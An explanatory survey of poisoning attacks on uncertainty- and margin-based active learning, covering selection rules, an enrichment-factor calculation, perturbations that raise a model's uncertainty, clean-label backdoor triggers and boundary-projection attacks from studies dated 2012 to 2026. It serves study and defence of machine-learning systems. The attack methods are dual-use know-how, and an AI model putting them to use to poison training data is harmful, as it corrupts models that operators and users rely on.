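# Attacks on uncertainty and margin sampling in active learning

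## How active learning chooses samples, and where an attacker can act

Active learning is a way of training a machine-learning model in which the model's predictions determine which samples people label next. It is meant to save labour, because unlabelled data are often plentiful but labelling takes people's time, sometimes an expert's. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) cites an estimate that marking the individual speech sounds in one minute of audio takes nearly seven hours. In active learning, people label the samples about which the model is least certain and leave the rest unlabelled.

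Active learning reduces labelling by using a selection rule, a formula that ranks unlabelled samples for labelling. The common rules are short and public, and in many applications strangers supply the samples. Someone who knows the rule might be able to craft samples that get labelled before everyone else's and so change what the model learns. Researchers have studied such attacks since at least 2012, first on simple classifiers and more recently on training data for language models.

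### Select, label, retrain

Active learning begins with a small labelled set, just large enough to train a first model. The model makes a prediction for each unlabelled sample, and the selection rule uses that prediction to score the sample. The top-ranked samples go to the labeller, the person or other source that assigns each one a class. The newly labelled samples join the training set, the model trains again, and the cycle repeats with new predictions. Papers also call the selection rule an acquisition, utility or query function, and the labeller an oracle.

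In *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, Lewis and Gale (1994) gave the scheme its usual name, uncertainty sampling. They wanted to sort newswire headlines into categories so rare that random labelling hardly helps. If one text in 1,000 belongs to a category, 500 random texts will usually contain no member of it. Their program started with three headlines known to belong to the category, then selected four more for labelling in each of 249 rounds, choosing those whose estimated probability of belonging was closest to 0.5. For six of the ten categories, a classifier trained on those 999 headlines did better on average than one trained on all 319,463. In some cases random sampling needed 500 times as many labels to do as well. Lewis and Gale suspected that their method of choosing word features worked poorly with large training sets, which may explain part of the advantage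 over the full set.

The rule scores each sample separately, so if one headline has a probability of 0.5, its exact copies do too and can fill a whole batch. To reduce redundancy, rather than to prevent sabotage, Lewis and Gale took half of each batch from just above 0.5 and half from just below, which normally limits exact duplicates to half the batch at most. An attacker who finds one input that the rule ranks highly can also exploit this separate scoring by submitting many near-copies of it.

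### Pools and streams

Some of the earliest active learners generated the inputs to be labelled. Human labellers struggled with these inputs. In a 1992 handwriting experiment that Settles recounts, many of the generated images contained no recognisable character. In most later work, the selection rule chooses among existing samples.

The unlabelled samples often form a pool. The system ranks the whole pool and sends the few most uncertain samples to the labeller. In the other common arrangement, samples arrive in a stream. The system sends each one for labelling if its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and otherwise discards it.

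An attacker faces different problems in pool-based and stream-based selection. In a pool, a poisoned sample, meaning an input that an attacker has crafted to enter the training data and change the model, has to outscore nearly all the other samples to be selected. A score that is high enough in one round may be too low in the next if the pool fills up with hard cases. Because the number of labels per round is fixed, each poisoned sample selected also displaces a clean one. In a stream, a sample only has to score above a threshold, so the attacker can ignore what everyone else submits. Unless the operator caps the number of labels, the labelling cost grows with the amount of poison.

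Settles says an advantage of stream selection is that the chosen samples are sure to be sensible, since they come from a real underlying distribution. That holds only if nobody plants samples in the stream. He also notes that most work assumes the pool is closed, meaning it doesn't change after collection. A closed pool gathered from public sources can still contain poisoned samples, but the attacker has to plant them before collection, and so probably before the model that will rank them exists.

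### Four measures of uncertainty

A classifier gives each class a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. Let p₁ be the highest of them and p₂ the second highest. Least confidence uses the top class alone:

least confidence = 1 − p₁

and the rule selects the sample with the largest value. Since this ignores everything below the top class, margin sampling, which Settles credits to Scheffer and colleagues in 2001, brings in the runner-up:

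margin = p₁ − p₂

Here the smallest value comes first, because a small margin means that the model can barely separate its two leading candidates. Entropy takes in all the classes:

entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where the sum runs over every class k. It measures how evenly the predicted probability is spread. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K for K classes, when all are equally likely. The largest value comes first.

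Three predictions over three classes show how the rules differ.

| Prediction | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.50, 0.48, 0.02) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| B (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.09 |
| C (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.39 |

Margin sampling picks A first because its two leading classes have almost equal probabilities. Least confidence and entropy both pick B, where the model does not strongly favour any of the three classes. C comes last under every rule. Least confidence and entropy can also rank samples differently. For example, a prediction of (0.48, 0.48, 0.04) scores higher than (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) on least confidence (0.52 to 0.50) but lower on entropy (0.83 to 1.04).

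The same crafted input can rank much higher under one selection rule than under another. Suppose an attacker gets a ten-class model to assign a probability of 0.5 to each of two classes. The margin is then zero, so no other input can rank higher under margin sampling. The same input scores 0.5 out of a possible 0.9 under least confidence, and 0.69 out of a possible 2.30 under entropy. To reach the maximum entropy, the attacker would have to make the model assign equal probability to all ten classes. How much this protects an operator depends on the other inputs in the pool. If the model is sure of almost all of them, an entropy of 0.69 may be enough for the crafted input to be selected. Settles reports mixed results from experiments comparing the rules, and suggests entropy when the goal is well-fitted probabilities and margin or least confidence when the goal is fewer classification errors.

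With only two classes, one has probability p and the other 1 − p. All three scores then depend only on how far p is from 0.5, so all three rules select the same sample, the one with p closest to 0.5. Penzel, Reimers and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Consistency of Uncertainty Sampling in Deep Active Learning*, give a short proof of this for a classifier with a single input variable.

A linear classifier for two classes can do without probabilities altogether. It describes each sample by a list of numbers x, computes w·x + b from a list of weights w and a constant b, and predicts one class if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. The decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the prediction changes, consists of the points where the result is exactly zero. A sample's distance from it is

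distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w, and the rule selects the sample with the smallest distance. This is a standard rule for support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible gap. Tong and Koller (2001), in *Support Vector Machine Active Learning with Applications to Text Classification*, developed active learning from a pool for these machines. Logistic regression, which converts w·x + b into a probability, produces the same ranking, since a result near zero becomes a probability near 0.5.

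Suppose w = (3, 4) and b = −5, so that ‖w‖ = 5. The sample (1, 1) lies at a distance of 2/5 = 0.4 from the boundary. The samples (3, −1) and (43, −31) both lie on the boundary, so they take priority over (1, 1), even though (43, −31) may be far from any genuine data. The distance does not depend on whether a sample resembles the others, and an attacker who knows w and b can find as many points at distance zero as they like.

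### Where the rules are in use

Uncertainty sampling remains the most common choice among people who use active learning for text. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language processing and gathered details of 33 projects since 2020 in which humans did the labelling. Thirteen of the projects (39%) used an uncertainty-based rule. Five used the next most common family, which looks for samples on which several models disagree. Uncertainty-based rules were more common in industry and government (50%) than in academia (25%). The numbers are small, and the organisers recruited partly by writing to people who had published on active learning, so the survey is better evidence of which rule users prefer than of how many people use active learning.

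Newer systems still use the old formulas. *DALL* (2026), a labelling system in which programmed rules assign provisional labels, uses margin sampling as one of three ways to pick items for a person to review. At least one commercial labelling service has used margin sampling by default.

Outsiders can supply the pool directly, as a recent example from hiring shows. In *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026) audited a tool that proposes a reading order for CVs on a Dutch platform for academic vacancies. A hiring committee marks some CVs as relevant or irrelevant, a logistic regression retrains after every label, and a button suggests which CV to judge next. In the first version, this was the unlabelled CV closest to the decision boundary. Applicants write the CVs, so under that rule the wording of an application influenced whether the committee would label it. The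 audit examined ordinary use, not attacks, and parts of the design would hinder an attacker, since applicants don't see the scores and the software discards each model when the session ends.

### The attacker's two tasks

An attacker who cannot control the labels needs a poisoned sample that will be selected and that will change the model in the desired way once an honest labeller has labelled it.

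Getting an input selected can conflict with getting it the label the attacker expects. An image of pure noise may produce a very uncertain prediction and be sent to the labeller, who will discard it as meaningless. An ordinary photograph will get the expected label, but a competent model already classifies it with high confidence, so the rule passes it over. An input that suits the attacker is one the model is uncertain about but a person can easily recognise.

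Penzel and colleagues analysed a system simple enough to show how a correct label can do harm. Each sample is a single number, and the boundary lies halfway between the averages of the two classes. In each round, the system selects a point at the current boundary for labelling. Whichever class the point is assigned to, it pulls that class's average towards the middle. If the averages are 0 and 4, with five samples in each class, the boundary is at 2. Assigning a new point at 2 to the lower class raises that class's average to 2/6, or 0.33, and moves the boundary to 2.17. With 500 samples in each class, the same label would move the boundary by only 0.002, which suggests that an attack is most effective early, when there are few labels.

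Penzel and colleagues proved that the boundary in this system always settles somewhere. They also showed that, when the two classes overlap, it can settle in the wrong place even without an attacker, because once the lower class's average has passed the correct boundary, no later label can bring it back. The proof assumes that the system can generate any point and have it labelled. With a finite pool the error is not permanent in the same way, although they argue that much the same happens when the pool is vast and the labelling budget is small. A distorted boundary after active learning therefore does not prove poisoning, so an experiment on attacks needs a comparison run with the same sampling rule and no poison in the pool.

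### What the attacker knows and wants

Researchers classify attackers by how much of the model they can see. A *white-box* attacker has the model's parameters and can compute any input's selection score before submitting it, as well as which small changes would raise that score. A *grey-box* attacker can send inputs to the model and read the confidence scores it returns, which are enough to compute least confidence, margin and entropy. A *black-box* attacker receives only the predicted label. It can still find the decision boundary by altering an input little by little until the label flips, but each step requires a query.

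Besides access to the model, an attacker needs a way to get samples into the pool or stream, and usually a good guess at the selection rule, the threshold or the other samples competing for selection. Timing also matters, because a sample's score may change after the next round of retraining. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who is strong in most of these respects. This attacker sees the current model's parameters just before selection and can alter some of the incoming samples, but has no access to the original training data and no influence over the labels. A job applicant facing the CV tool would be at the other extreme, with one document to submit and no view of any prediction.

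An attacker's least ambitious aim is to waste labels, which only requires getting samples selected. The CV audit gives an idea of the possible waste, because uncertainty sampling added a lot of reading there even with no attacker. In simulations with 300 synthetic CVs, Mohammadi and colleagues found that only 22 of the 120 CVs that uncertainty sampling sent for labelling were relevant, against about 60 with random labelling. To find 95% of the relevant candidates, the committee had to read 82% of the pile, compared with 69% under random labelling and 65% with no labelling. The model's ranking was only slightly worse than under random labelling, so almost all of the loss was extra reading. An attacker could add to that reading without damaging the model by filling the region near the boundary with irrelevant documents.

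A more damaging aim is to lower accuracy, either by diverting labeling effort from informative samples or by shifting the model's decision boundary. The operator has a fair chance of noticing, because accuracy on a clean test set will fall.

A *backdoor* is harder to notice. The model learns to give the attacker's chosen class to any input that carries a certain pattern, the trigger, and otherwise behaves normally. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs carrying the trigger that receive the attacker's class. In the simplest version, the attacker adds the trigger to samples of other classes and labels them all with the target class. This doesn't work in active learning if the labeller is honest, so the attacker uses *clean-label* poison, which consists of samples whose labels look correct to a person. Imagine a spam filter that learns from messages its users submit. An attacker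 sends in harmless newsletters that all contain the same unusual phrase, and the labeller rightly marks them as legitimate. If the filter learns to treat the phrase as a sign of legitimate mail, the attacker can later add it to spam. With images, the trigger can be too faint for a person to notice. Zhi and colleagues describe the weakness as a mismatch in perception, because people label a picture by what it shows, while a model may learn any pattern that occurs with the label.

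### How far selection can magnify poison

Some simple counting shows how much a selection rule can do for a small amount of poison. Let the pool contain N samples, of which a share r is poison. Let s be the survival rate of the poison, the fraction of it that the rule sends for labelling, which attack papers call the selection rate. Let c be the survival rate of the clean samples. The labeller then receives r·s·N poisoned samples and (1 − r)·c·N clean ones, and the poison's share of the labelled set is

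r·s / (r·s + (1 − r)·c)

The enrichment factor E is this share divided by the poison's share of the pool, r:

E = s / (r·s + (1 − r)·c)

*Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (2026) states the same identity for programs that select training examples for language models. The identity holds for any selection method because it uses only counts of the samples that go in and come out. Random selection treats poison and clean samples alike, so s equals c on average and E is about 1. When poison is rare enough, E is close to s/c.

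Suppose a pool of 100,000 samples contains 100 poisoned ones (0.1%), and the rule selects all of them along with 1% of the clean samples (999). The labeller then receives 1,099 samples, about 9% of which are poisoned. The enrichment factor is 91, slightly below the survival-rate ratio of 100. Random selection of the same number of samples would have included about one poisoned sample.

The denominator in the formula for E is also the fraction of the whole pool that the labeller sees, q. So E = s/q, and since s cannot exceed 1, E cannot exceed 1/q. An operator who labels a tenth of the pool limits enrichment to 10, and one who labels a thousandth allows up to 1,000. The more labelling active learning saves, the more enrichment an attacker could achieve. Lewis and Gale labelled 999 headlines out of 319,463, so the maximum enrichment was about 320. If 100 headlines had been certain to be selected,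 they would have made up 0.03% of the collection and 10% of the training set.

These figures measure only selection. Poison that makes up 9% of a labelled set can ruin a model or barely affect it, depending on what the model learns from the poisoned samples.

An attack's two survival rates can also vary with the amount of poison among the candidates. When the number of labels is limited, a large amount of poison displaces clean samples, and eventually the poisoned samples compete with each other. In one test in *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, cutting the poison from 10% of the candidates to 0.5% raised the enrichment factor from 7.04 to 12.81, but the poison's share of the selected data fell from about 70% to about 6%.

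## Can small changes to an input control its uncertainty score?

To get an ordinary photograph selected for labelling, an attacker could alter it so slightly that a person still sees the same thing but the model becomes unsure. Researchers have tested such changes since at least 2020, mostly without active learning in mind. They were concerned because operators use uncertainty scores to decide which predictions a person should check.

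### Why small changes add up

A logistic model with two classes shows how this can work. The model computes a score z = w·x + b, known as the logit, and converts it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The margin is then

margin = |2p − 1| = tanh(|z| / 2)

The margin depends only on the size of the logit, through the function tanh, which is 0 at zero and rises towards 1. To make the margin zero, an attacker therefore has to bring the logit to zero.

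Suppose the attacker can change each input value by at most e. Changing one value by the full amount moves the logit by e times the absolute size of that value's weight, and the attacker can choose the direction. If all the changes push the same way, the logit moves by

e · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

and no other permitted change moves it further. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, derive the same bound for the prediction of a linear regression.

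If the model gives an image a probability of 0.98, the logit is ln(0.98/0.02), or about 3.89. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so if the mean absolute weight is 0.05, the absolute weights add up to 153.6. Changing each value by 3.89/153.6, or about 0.025, can therefore reduce the margin from 0.96 to zero. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that is six or seven of the 255 steps in a standard image file, and many experiments allow changes of up to eight steps.

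The attack works because thousands of tiny shifts add up. If the input had only ten values and the mean weight were the same, each value would have to change by 7.8, far more than the whole brightness scale. If the attacker guessed the direction of each shift at random, most of the shifts would cancel out, and the logit would typically move by about 0.07 (assuming weights of equal magnitude). An attacker who knows the weights can choose the right directions, as in the earliest attacks on active learning, which moved points onto the boundary of a linear classifier.

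An attacker who knows a neural network's parameters can compute how the uncertainty score responds to a small change in each pixel, even though the network has no single weight for each pixel. The attacker then changes the image slightly in the direction that best moves the score as intended, and repeats the process within the permitted limit. The calculation for the linear model doesn't show how much an attacker can change the score this way, so finding out takes experiments.

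### Raising uncertainty and lowering it

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) described two kinds of attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*. An underconfidence attack raises uncertainty, which creates more work for the people who check doubtful cases. An overconfidence attack lowers it, so that bad predictions escape a check. They tested only overconfidence attacks, but when they used a standard attack that tries to change the predicted class, uncertainty first rose as the image approached the decision boundary, then fell as it moved into the other class.

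Standard attacks can therefore make a model wrong with high confidence. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports this pattern for CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. Three strong attacks on the predicted class lowered entropy on most of 16 datasets. An attacker who wants an image selected for labelling has to stop near the decision boundary or target the uncertainty score directly.

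Arce and colleagues trained a small neural network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and used entropy as the uncertainty score. They altered digits to raise the score, and altered images of letters, which the network had never seen, to lower it. For the digits, the attack pushed the prediction towards equal probability for all ten classes. The total change, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, was at most 0.5. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit, that is about 0.018 per pixel.

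At that limit, the attack raised the digits' entropy so much that entropy was nearly useless for telling digits from letters. Lowering the letters' entropy was harder, though stronger changes lowered it further. Arce and colleagues then mixed digits and letters in equal numbers, attacked both, and kept only the images with the lowest entropy. Without an attack, these were mostly digits, which the network classified well. Under attack, accuracy fell sharply whatever share of the images they kept. This test is closer to active learning than comparing scores alone, because active learning also selects inputs by how they rank against each other.

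In this experiment, raising an image's uncertainty was easier than lowering it, which helps an attacker who wants uncertainty sampling to select the image for labelling. Lowering the uncertainty would serve a different purpose, such as keeping an informative image away from the labeller. A system that rejects highly uncertain inputs as suspicious is better protected, since an attacker has to lower the score to get past it.

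The logistic model suggests one reason for the difference. If the logit moves from 3.89 to zero, entropy rises from 0.10 to 0.69. If it moves the same distance the other way, entropy falls only to 0.004, because it was already close to zero. That can't fully explain Arce and colleagues' result, since the letters started with high entropy that could have fallen much further. The comparison is also between different kinds of images, and the network had learned only one kind.

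Earlier results show a less consistent difference. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) attacked four models that predict a Dirichlet distribution over possible class probabilities and use its spread to measure uncertainty. The models were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and were supposed to give higher uncertainty to images of house numbers. The table shows how well uncertainty separated the two kinds of image, on a scale where 100 is perfect, when the total change to an image was at most 0.5.

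| Model | No attack | Uncertainty of photographs raised | Uncertainty of house numbers lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 81.8 | 22.4 | 23.3 |
| PriorNet | 54.4 | 17.9 | 19.5 |
| DDNet | 82.8 | 28.9 | 20.8 |
| EvNet | 80.3 | 21.7 | 34.6 |

Raising uncertainty did clearly more damage than lowering it only for EvNet, while lowering it did more damage for DDNet. The difference seems to depend on the model and the data. An attacker on active learning needs to raise uncertainty, and this worked in both studies. Attacks can also raise uncertainty by accident. *JevBreak* (2026) tested seven AI decision systems and found that failed attempts to steer a decision still pushed 66% to 91% of the attacked confident decisions below the threshold for human review.

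### Do Bayesian models and ensembles resist better?

An ordinary classifier has one set of weights and turns its final scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. A Bayesian neural network, the kind that Arce and colleagues attacked, averages the predictions of many plausible sets of weights. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. If the predictions disagree, the average is uncertain, which should help identify unusual inputs.

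Averaging an ensemble's predictions may help less against an attacker who wants high uncertainty. The attacker has to make the members agree to lower the ensemble's uncertainty, but can raise it just by making them disagree, even if each member's own uncertainty stays low. For example, if half the members assign probability 1 to "cat" for an image and the other half assign probability 1 to "dog", the averaged probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 and the margin is zero.

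Some early evidence favoured Bayesian networks. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compared them with ordinary networks on images of digits and small images of clothing. The more accurate networks were less robust among the ordinary ones, but more robust among Bayesian ones trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but unusually exact method.

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, disputed the general claim that Bayesian networks are naturally robust. They found implementation errors in the code behind several earlier results and saw no sign of robustness after fixing them. They then trained networks with four Bayesian methods, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and defeated them all with fairly simple attacks. In one test, a network was supposed to reject unfamiliar images because of their high uncertainty. The attacks raised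 the uncertainty of familiar images, so most of the images it rejected were familiar.

Ensembles of five networks did poorly against the attacks that Ledda and colleagues tested in 2023. They compared them with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and averages the predictions over many runs. On CIFAR-10, changing each input value by up to 8/255 reduced the variance between predictions from similar starting levels to around 0.000001 for ensembles and 0.0001 for dropout that was also used in training. Ledda and colleagues suggested that larger ensembles might resist better but would need more computing. The attacks only lowered uncertainty, so the results don't show which method would best resist an attacker who raises it to get inputs selected.

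### Robust training narrows the range

The standard defence against altered inputs is adversarial training. At each step, the training program alters the images to increase the model's error, then trains the model on them with their correct labels. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) tested whether this also protects uncertainty scores. They used 23 publicly available models trained this way, 15 for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each of 8,000 test images per dataset, they pushed entropy as high and as low as they could and recorded the difference, which they called the uncertainty span.

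With changes of up to 8/255, the models' average spans on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.34 to 0.92, out of a possible 2.30. This excludes one model with a smaller span, whose design interferes with the attack and makes the result unreliable. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, they ranged from 1.35 to 2.27, out of a possible 6.91. Ledda and colleagues concluded that adversarial training protects uncertainty without a special defence.

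They support this with a calculation for two classes. Suppose the true probability of a class is q, and an attacker can shift the model's predicted probability by β. Ordinary training leads towards a prediction of q. Adversarial training leads towards

q − β(2q − 1)

which is closer to 0.5. With q = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the prediction becomes 0.82 and its entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.47. The model is less confident to begin with, so an attacker has further to go to make it very confident. Raising entropy to its maximum also becomes harder, because with two classes the maximum lies on the decision boundary, and adversarial training makes it harder to push inputs that far.

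This is good news for an operator, but the averages may understate the risk in active learning. In four of the CIFAR-10 models, the attack that raised entropy left some images with entropy near 0.1 and raised others to about 1.6. An attacker with access to the model can test many photographs and submit only those whose entropy rises enough. A model's general lack of confidence doesn't hinder selection from a pool, because only the images' ranking matters. Resistance to misclassification was an imperfect guide to the span. The model with the largest CIFAR-10 span classified 64% of images correctly under attack, while one with a span of 0.34 classified 52% correctly. The ranking of models includes no ordinarily trained model, so it doesn't measure how much adversarial training reduced the span.

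Training a model directly on uncertainty attacks can make it treat almost everything as unfamiliar, which would make its classifications useless for choosing what to label. This happened to DDNet when Kopetzki and colleagues trained it this way. They calculated the share of images that the model correctly classified as familiar or unfamiliar, with a guarantee that small changes would not alter the classification. At one noise level, the training raised that share from 8.7% to 100% for house numbers but cut it from 88.7% to 4.4% for ordinary photographs.

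*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025), a follow-up, reports better results from training on a mixture of attacks. Its experiments used Bayesian networks trained on MNIST and allowed a total change of 2, four times the earlier limit. An attack that raised entropy reduced the undefended network's accuracy from 0.96 to 0.89, while an attack on the predicted class reduced it to 0.06. Under the entropy attack, standard adversarial training gave an accuracy of 0.79, down from 0.87 on unaltered images. Training on a mixture of attacks gave 0.94, down from 0.97. Accuracy measures how often the predicted class was correct, so these figures don't show how far entropy rose. In a separate test that discarded the most uncertain half of a mixed set of images, the network trained on mixed attacks was among the best at every attack strength.

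### How much the attacker has to see

Most of these experiments assume a white-box attacker. In their earlier study, Arce and colleagues also tested attackers with limited knowledge, against models that predict a numerical value. On a wine-quality dataset, the attacker tried to change both the average and the spread of the predicted quality. Guessing the wrong network design or having only a third of the training data made little difference, but the attack was much weaker when the attacker was limited to the seven least informative of the eleven measurements. In a simpler simulated task, an attacker with different data and starting assumptions failed to raise uncertainty at any attack strength.

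A more recent experiment shows more clearly how much each level of access helps an attacker. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, studied four models that answer questions about images. They changed each value in an image by at most 8/255 and required every answer to stay identical, character for character. The attack lowered confidence in correct answers and raised it in wrong ones.

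They measured the result with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where chance is 0.5. On all three sets of questions, the median AUROC across seven ways of reading confidence from the models was between 0.72 and 0.83 before the attack and at most 0.09 after it. The attacker had to know which answers were correct to do this much damage. An attacker who only wants inputs selected for labelling doesn't need to know this, because lowering confidence works whether the model's answer is right or wrong.

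Khanmohammadi and colleagues then took confidence from a second, independently trained model. Its AUROC averaged 0.66 on unaltered images and 0.57 on images altered to fool the first model. The AUROC was 0.60 when the attacker could see only the second model's decisions, 0.48 when the attacker could read its scores, and 0.29 when the attacker had full access to its parameters. Ranking samples with a model that outsiders cannot query could therefore give an operator some protection. Re-encoding the images may also help. In a partial test, JPEG compression shrank the range over which the attack could move confidence by between a quarter and two thirds. The experiments did not cover methods that estimate uncertainty from several answers to the same question.

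### From a high score to a changed model

None of these studies put the altered inputs through a full round of selection, labelling and retraining. The 2026 attacks transferred poorly between models, which suggests that a high score might not last through retraining. But a retrained model is usually much more like its previous version than like an independently built model, so the score might last a round or two.

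The experiments also mostly measured entropy, variance or confidence. They did not test whether margin sampling, where an attacker only has to create a tie between two classes, is easier to attack than entropy sampling in a pool with a fixed number of labels.

It is even less clear what the model would learn. The changes are small enough that a labeller would usually give the image its correct class, and adversarial training deliberately uses altered images with correct labels. Selecting such an image could waste a label and still make the model slightly more robust.

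## Points placed on the boundary of a linear classifier, 2012 to 2017

Years before most of the experiments on neural networks, researchers traced attacks through selection, labelling and retraining in much simpler classifiers. In *Sampling Attack against Active Learning in Adversarial Environment*, Zhao, Long and colleagues (2012) attacked naive Bayes, which estimates how common each feature is in each class and combines the estimates as if the features were independent. Their intended applications were intrusion detection and spam filtering, where the people the classifier is meant to catch also supply some of its data. Their adding attack inserts samples into the data available to the learner, and their deleting attack removes samples from it. Both lowered the learner's sampling efficiency, so it gained less from its labels.

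A deleting attack needs no crafted sample. An intruder could, for example, hold back the traffic that would improve the classifier most, leaving the labeller with less useful samples. The enrichment factor can't detect this, because the labelled set contains no poison. If an attacker instead adds useless samples, and they take up a share g of the labels, the operator needs 1/(1 − g) times as many labels to get the same number of useful ones, which is twice as many when g is 0.5 and ten times as many when it is 0.9.

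Brad Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Active Learning* (2014) that security classifiers constantly need new labels because attackers keep changing their content to evade them. Security teams therefore can't simply label less. The paper, which sets out open problems, describes weaknesses that are specific to active learning and others that active learning makes worse, and it proposes a software testbed called SALT for studying them. It also describes an attack on a support vector machine, which later authors disputed.

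### Wasted labels without an attacker

Uncertainty sampling can waste many labels even without an attack. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight selection methods, including least confidence and entropy, on four datasets with five models that answer written questions about images. None of the methods consistently did better than random selection.

To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained models on all the available questions and recorded how much probability each model assigned to the correct answer during training. For 25% to 30% of the questions, this probability started low and stayed low. They examined 100 of these questions, chosen at random from two datasets, and found that all of them belonged to a few recognisable groups. Some required reading text in the picture, some required outside knowledge, and others had several reasonable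 answers. They called these groups collective outliers because the questions differ from the rest of the data as a group, though not always individually.

When a question asks about a word on a sign, a model that cannot read gives every answer a low probability, so uncertainty sampling ranks the question highly. The model learns little from the labeller's answer, and similar questions rank just as highly in the next round. The selection methods chose many of these unlearnable questions early and moved to easier ones only as the unlearnable ones ran low.

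When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, starting with the questions that looked hardest to learn, active learning became two to three times as label-efficient as random selection. Removing a quarter or a tenth helped less. This confirms the diagnosis, but the method isn't usable in practice because they needed the correct answers to the whole pool to decide what to remove. Half the pool is more than the 25% to 30% that the models failed to learn, so they must have removed many other questions too.

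An attacker could imitate collective outliers by submitting genuine questions that the model can't answer. The attacker would have to guess the model's weaknesses but wouldn't need access to its predictions. The model would also stay uncertain about these questions after retraining, whereas retraining usually moves the decision boundary away from a point placed on it. Because collective outliers also occur without an attacker, an operator who finds that the labeller is wasting effort can't conclude that somebody is attacking.

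### Projecting samples onto the boundary

In *Adversarial Learning*, David Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017) tested an attack meant to both damage the model and waste labels. The learner, a two-class linear support vector machine, used uncertainty sampling to pick one sample per round for a simulated labeller. The attacker knew the labelled samples, the pool and the current boundary, and could add one sample to the pool per round.

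The attacker starts with real samples and projects each of them onto the boundary, which means moving it to the nearest point where w·x + b is zero. The standard formula for the projected point x′ is

x′ = x − ((w·x + b) / ‖w‖²) w

Substituting x′ into the classifier gives w·x′ + b = (w·x + b) − (w·x + b) = 0, so the new point lies exactly on the boundary. For the earlier example with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the sample (1, 1) has a score of 2, and ‖w‖² is 25. Subtracting (2/25)w moves the sample a distance of 0.4, to (0.76, 0.68).

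Genuine samples almost never lie exactly on the boundary, so strict uncertainty sampling picks the attacker's sample every time. After each retraining, the attacker projects the samples onto the new boundary. Both of the study's experiments began with ten labelled samples and a pool of 190 unlabelled ones. Each round, the crafted sample was one of 191 candidates and received the only label, an enrichment factor of 191. After 15 rounds, the training set contained 15 crafted samples and the original ten genuine ones.

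Every point on the boundary has the same uncertainty, so the attacker can choose whichever of the projected samples would do the most harm. David Miller and colleagues had the attacker choose the projected sample with the lowest expected utility, a measure that some active learners use to find the sample that should help most.

To calculate the expected utility of a candidate, the attacker retrains the classifier once for each of the two labels that the candidate could receive:

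U = P(1) · A(1) + P(2) · A(2)

Here P(1) and P(2) are the current probabilities that the candidate belongs to class 1 or class 2. A(1) is an estimate of how well the classifier would do if retrained with the candidate in class 1, averaged over all labelled and unlabelled samples, and A(2) is the same for class 2. For a labelled sample, the estimate is the probability the retrained classifier gives to the known label. For an unlabelled sample, it is the probability that the current and retrained classifiers would agree if each drew a class at random from its own predicted probabilities.

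Suppose the current classifier gives an unlabelled sample a probability of 0.9 for class 1. If the retrained classifier also gives 0.9, the sample contributes 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82. If the retrained classifier gives only 0.3, the contribution falls to 0.9 · 0.3 + 0.1 · 0.7 = 0.34. A candidate therefore has low expected utility if labelling it would make the classifier less sure of its predictions or reverse them. The attacker doesn't need to know the true classes of the unlabelled samples, or which label the candidate will receive. The drawback is computing time, because 200 candidates with two possible labels each require 400 retrained classifiers per round, though this is manageable for a small linear model.

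Zhi and colleagues describe their 2025 backdoor method as the first framework to poison training data through the selection rule. The 2017 attack had already done this, although it lowered overall accuracy and did not plant a backdoor.

### Two clouds of points

David Miller and colleagues took the problem for their first experiment from the 2014 paper. Each sample is a point in the plane. The two classes form equal round clouds centred at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so they overlap slightly. The best possible boundary, the vertical axis, misclassifies about 2.3% of points. The simulated labeller always gave the class that this boundary predicts, so it never made a mistake that helped the attacker.

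In one run, the boundary had visibly tilted after nine crafted samples, even though every label was correct. Suppose the current boundary is the vertical line through (0.5, 0), which misclassifies 3.7% of points. The attacker submits the point (0.5, 2), and the labeller correctly puts it in the right-hand class. If the existing samples fix the line at (0.5, 0), the line must tilt to pass to the left of the new point. A line through (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 2) classifies the new point correctly but misclassifies 5.1% of points.

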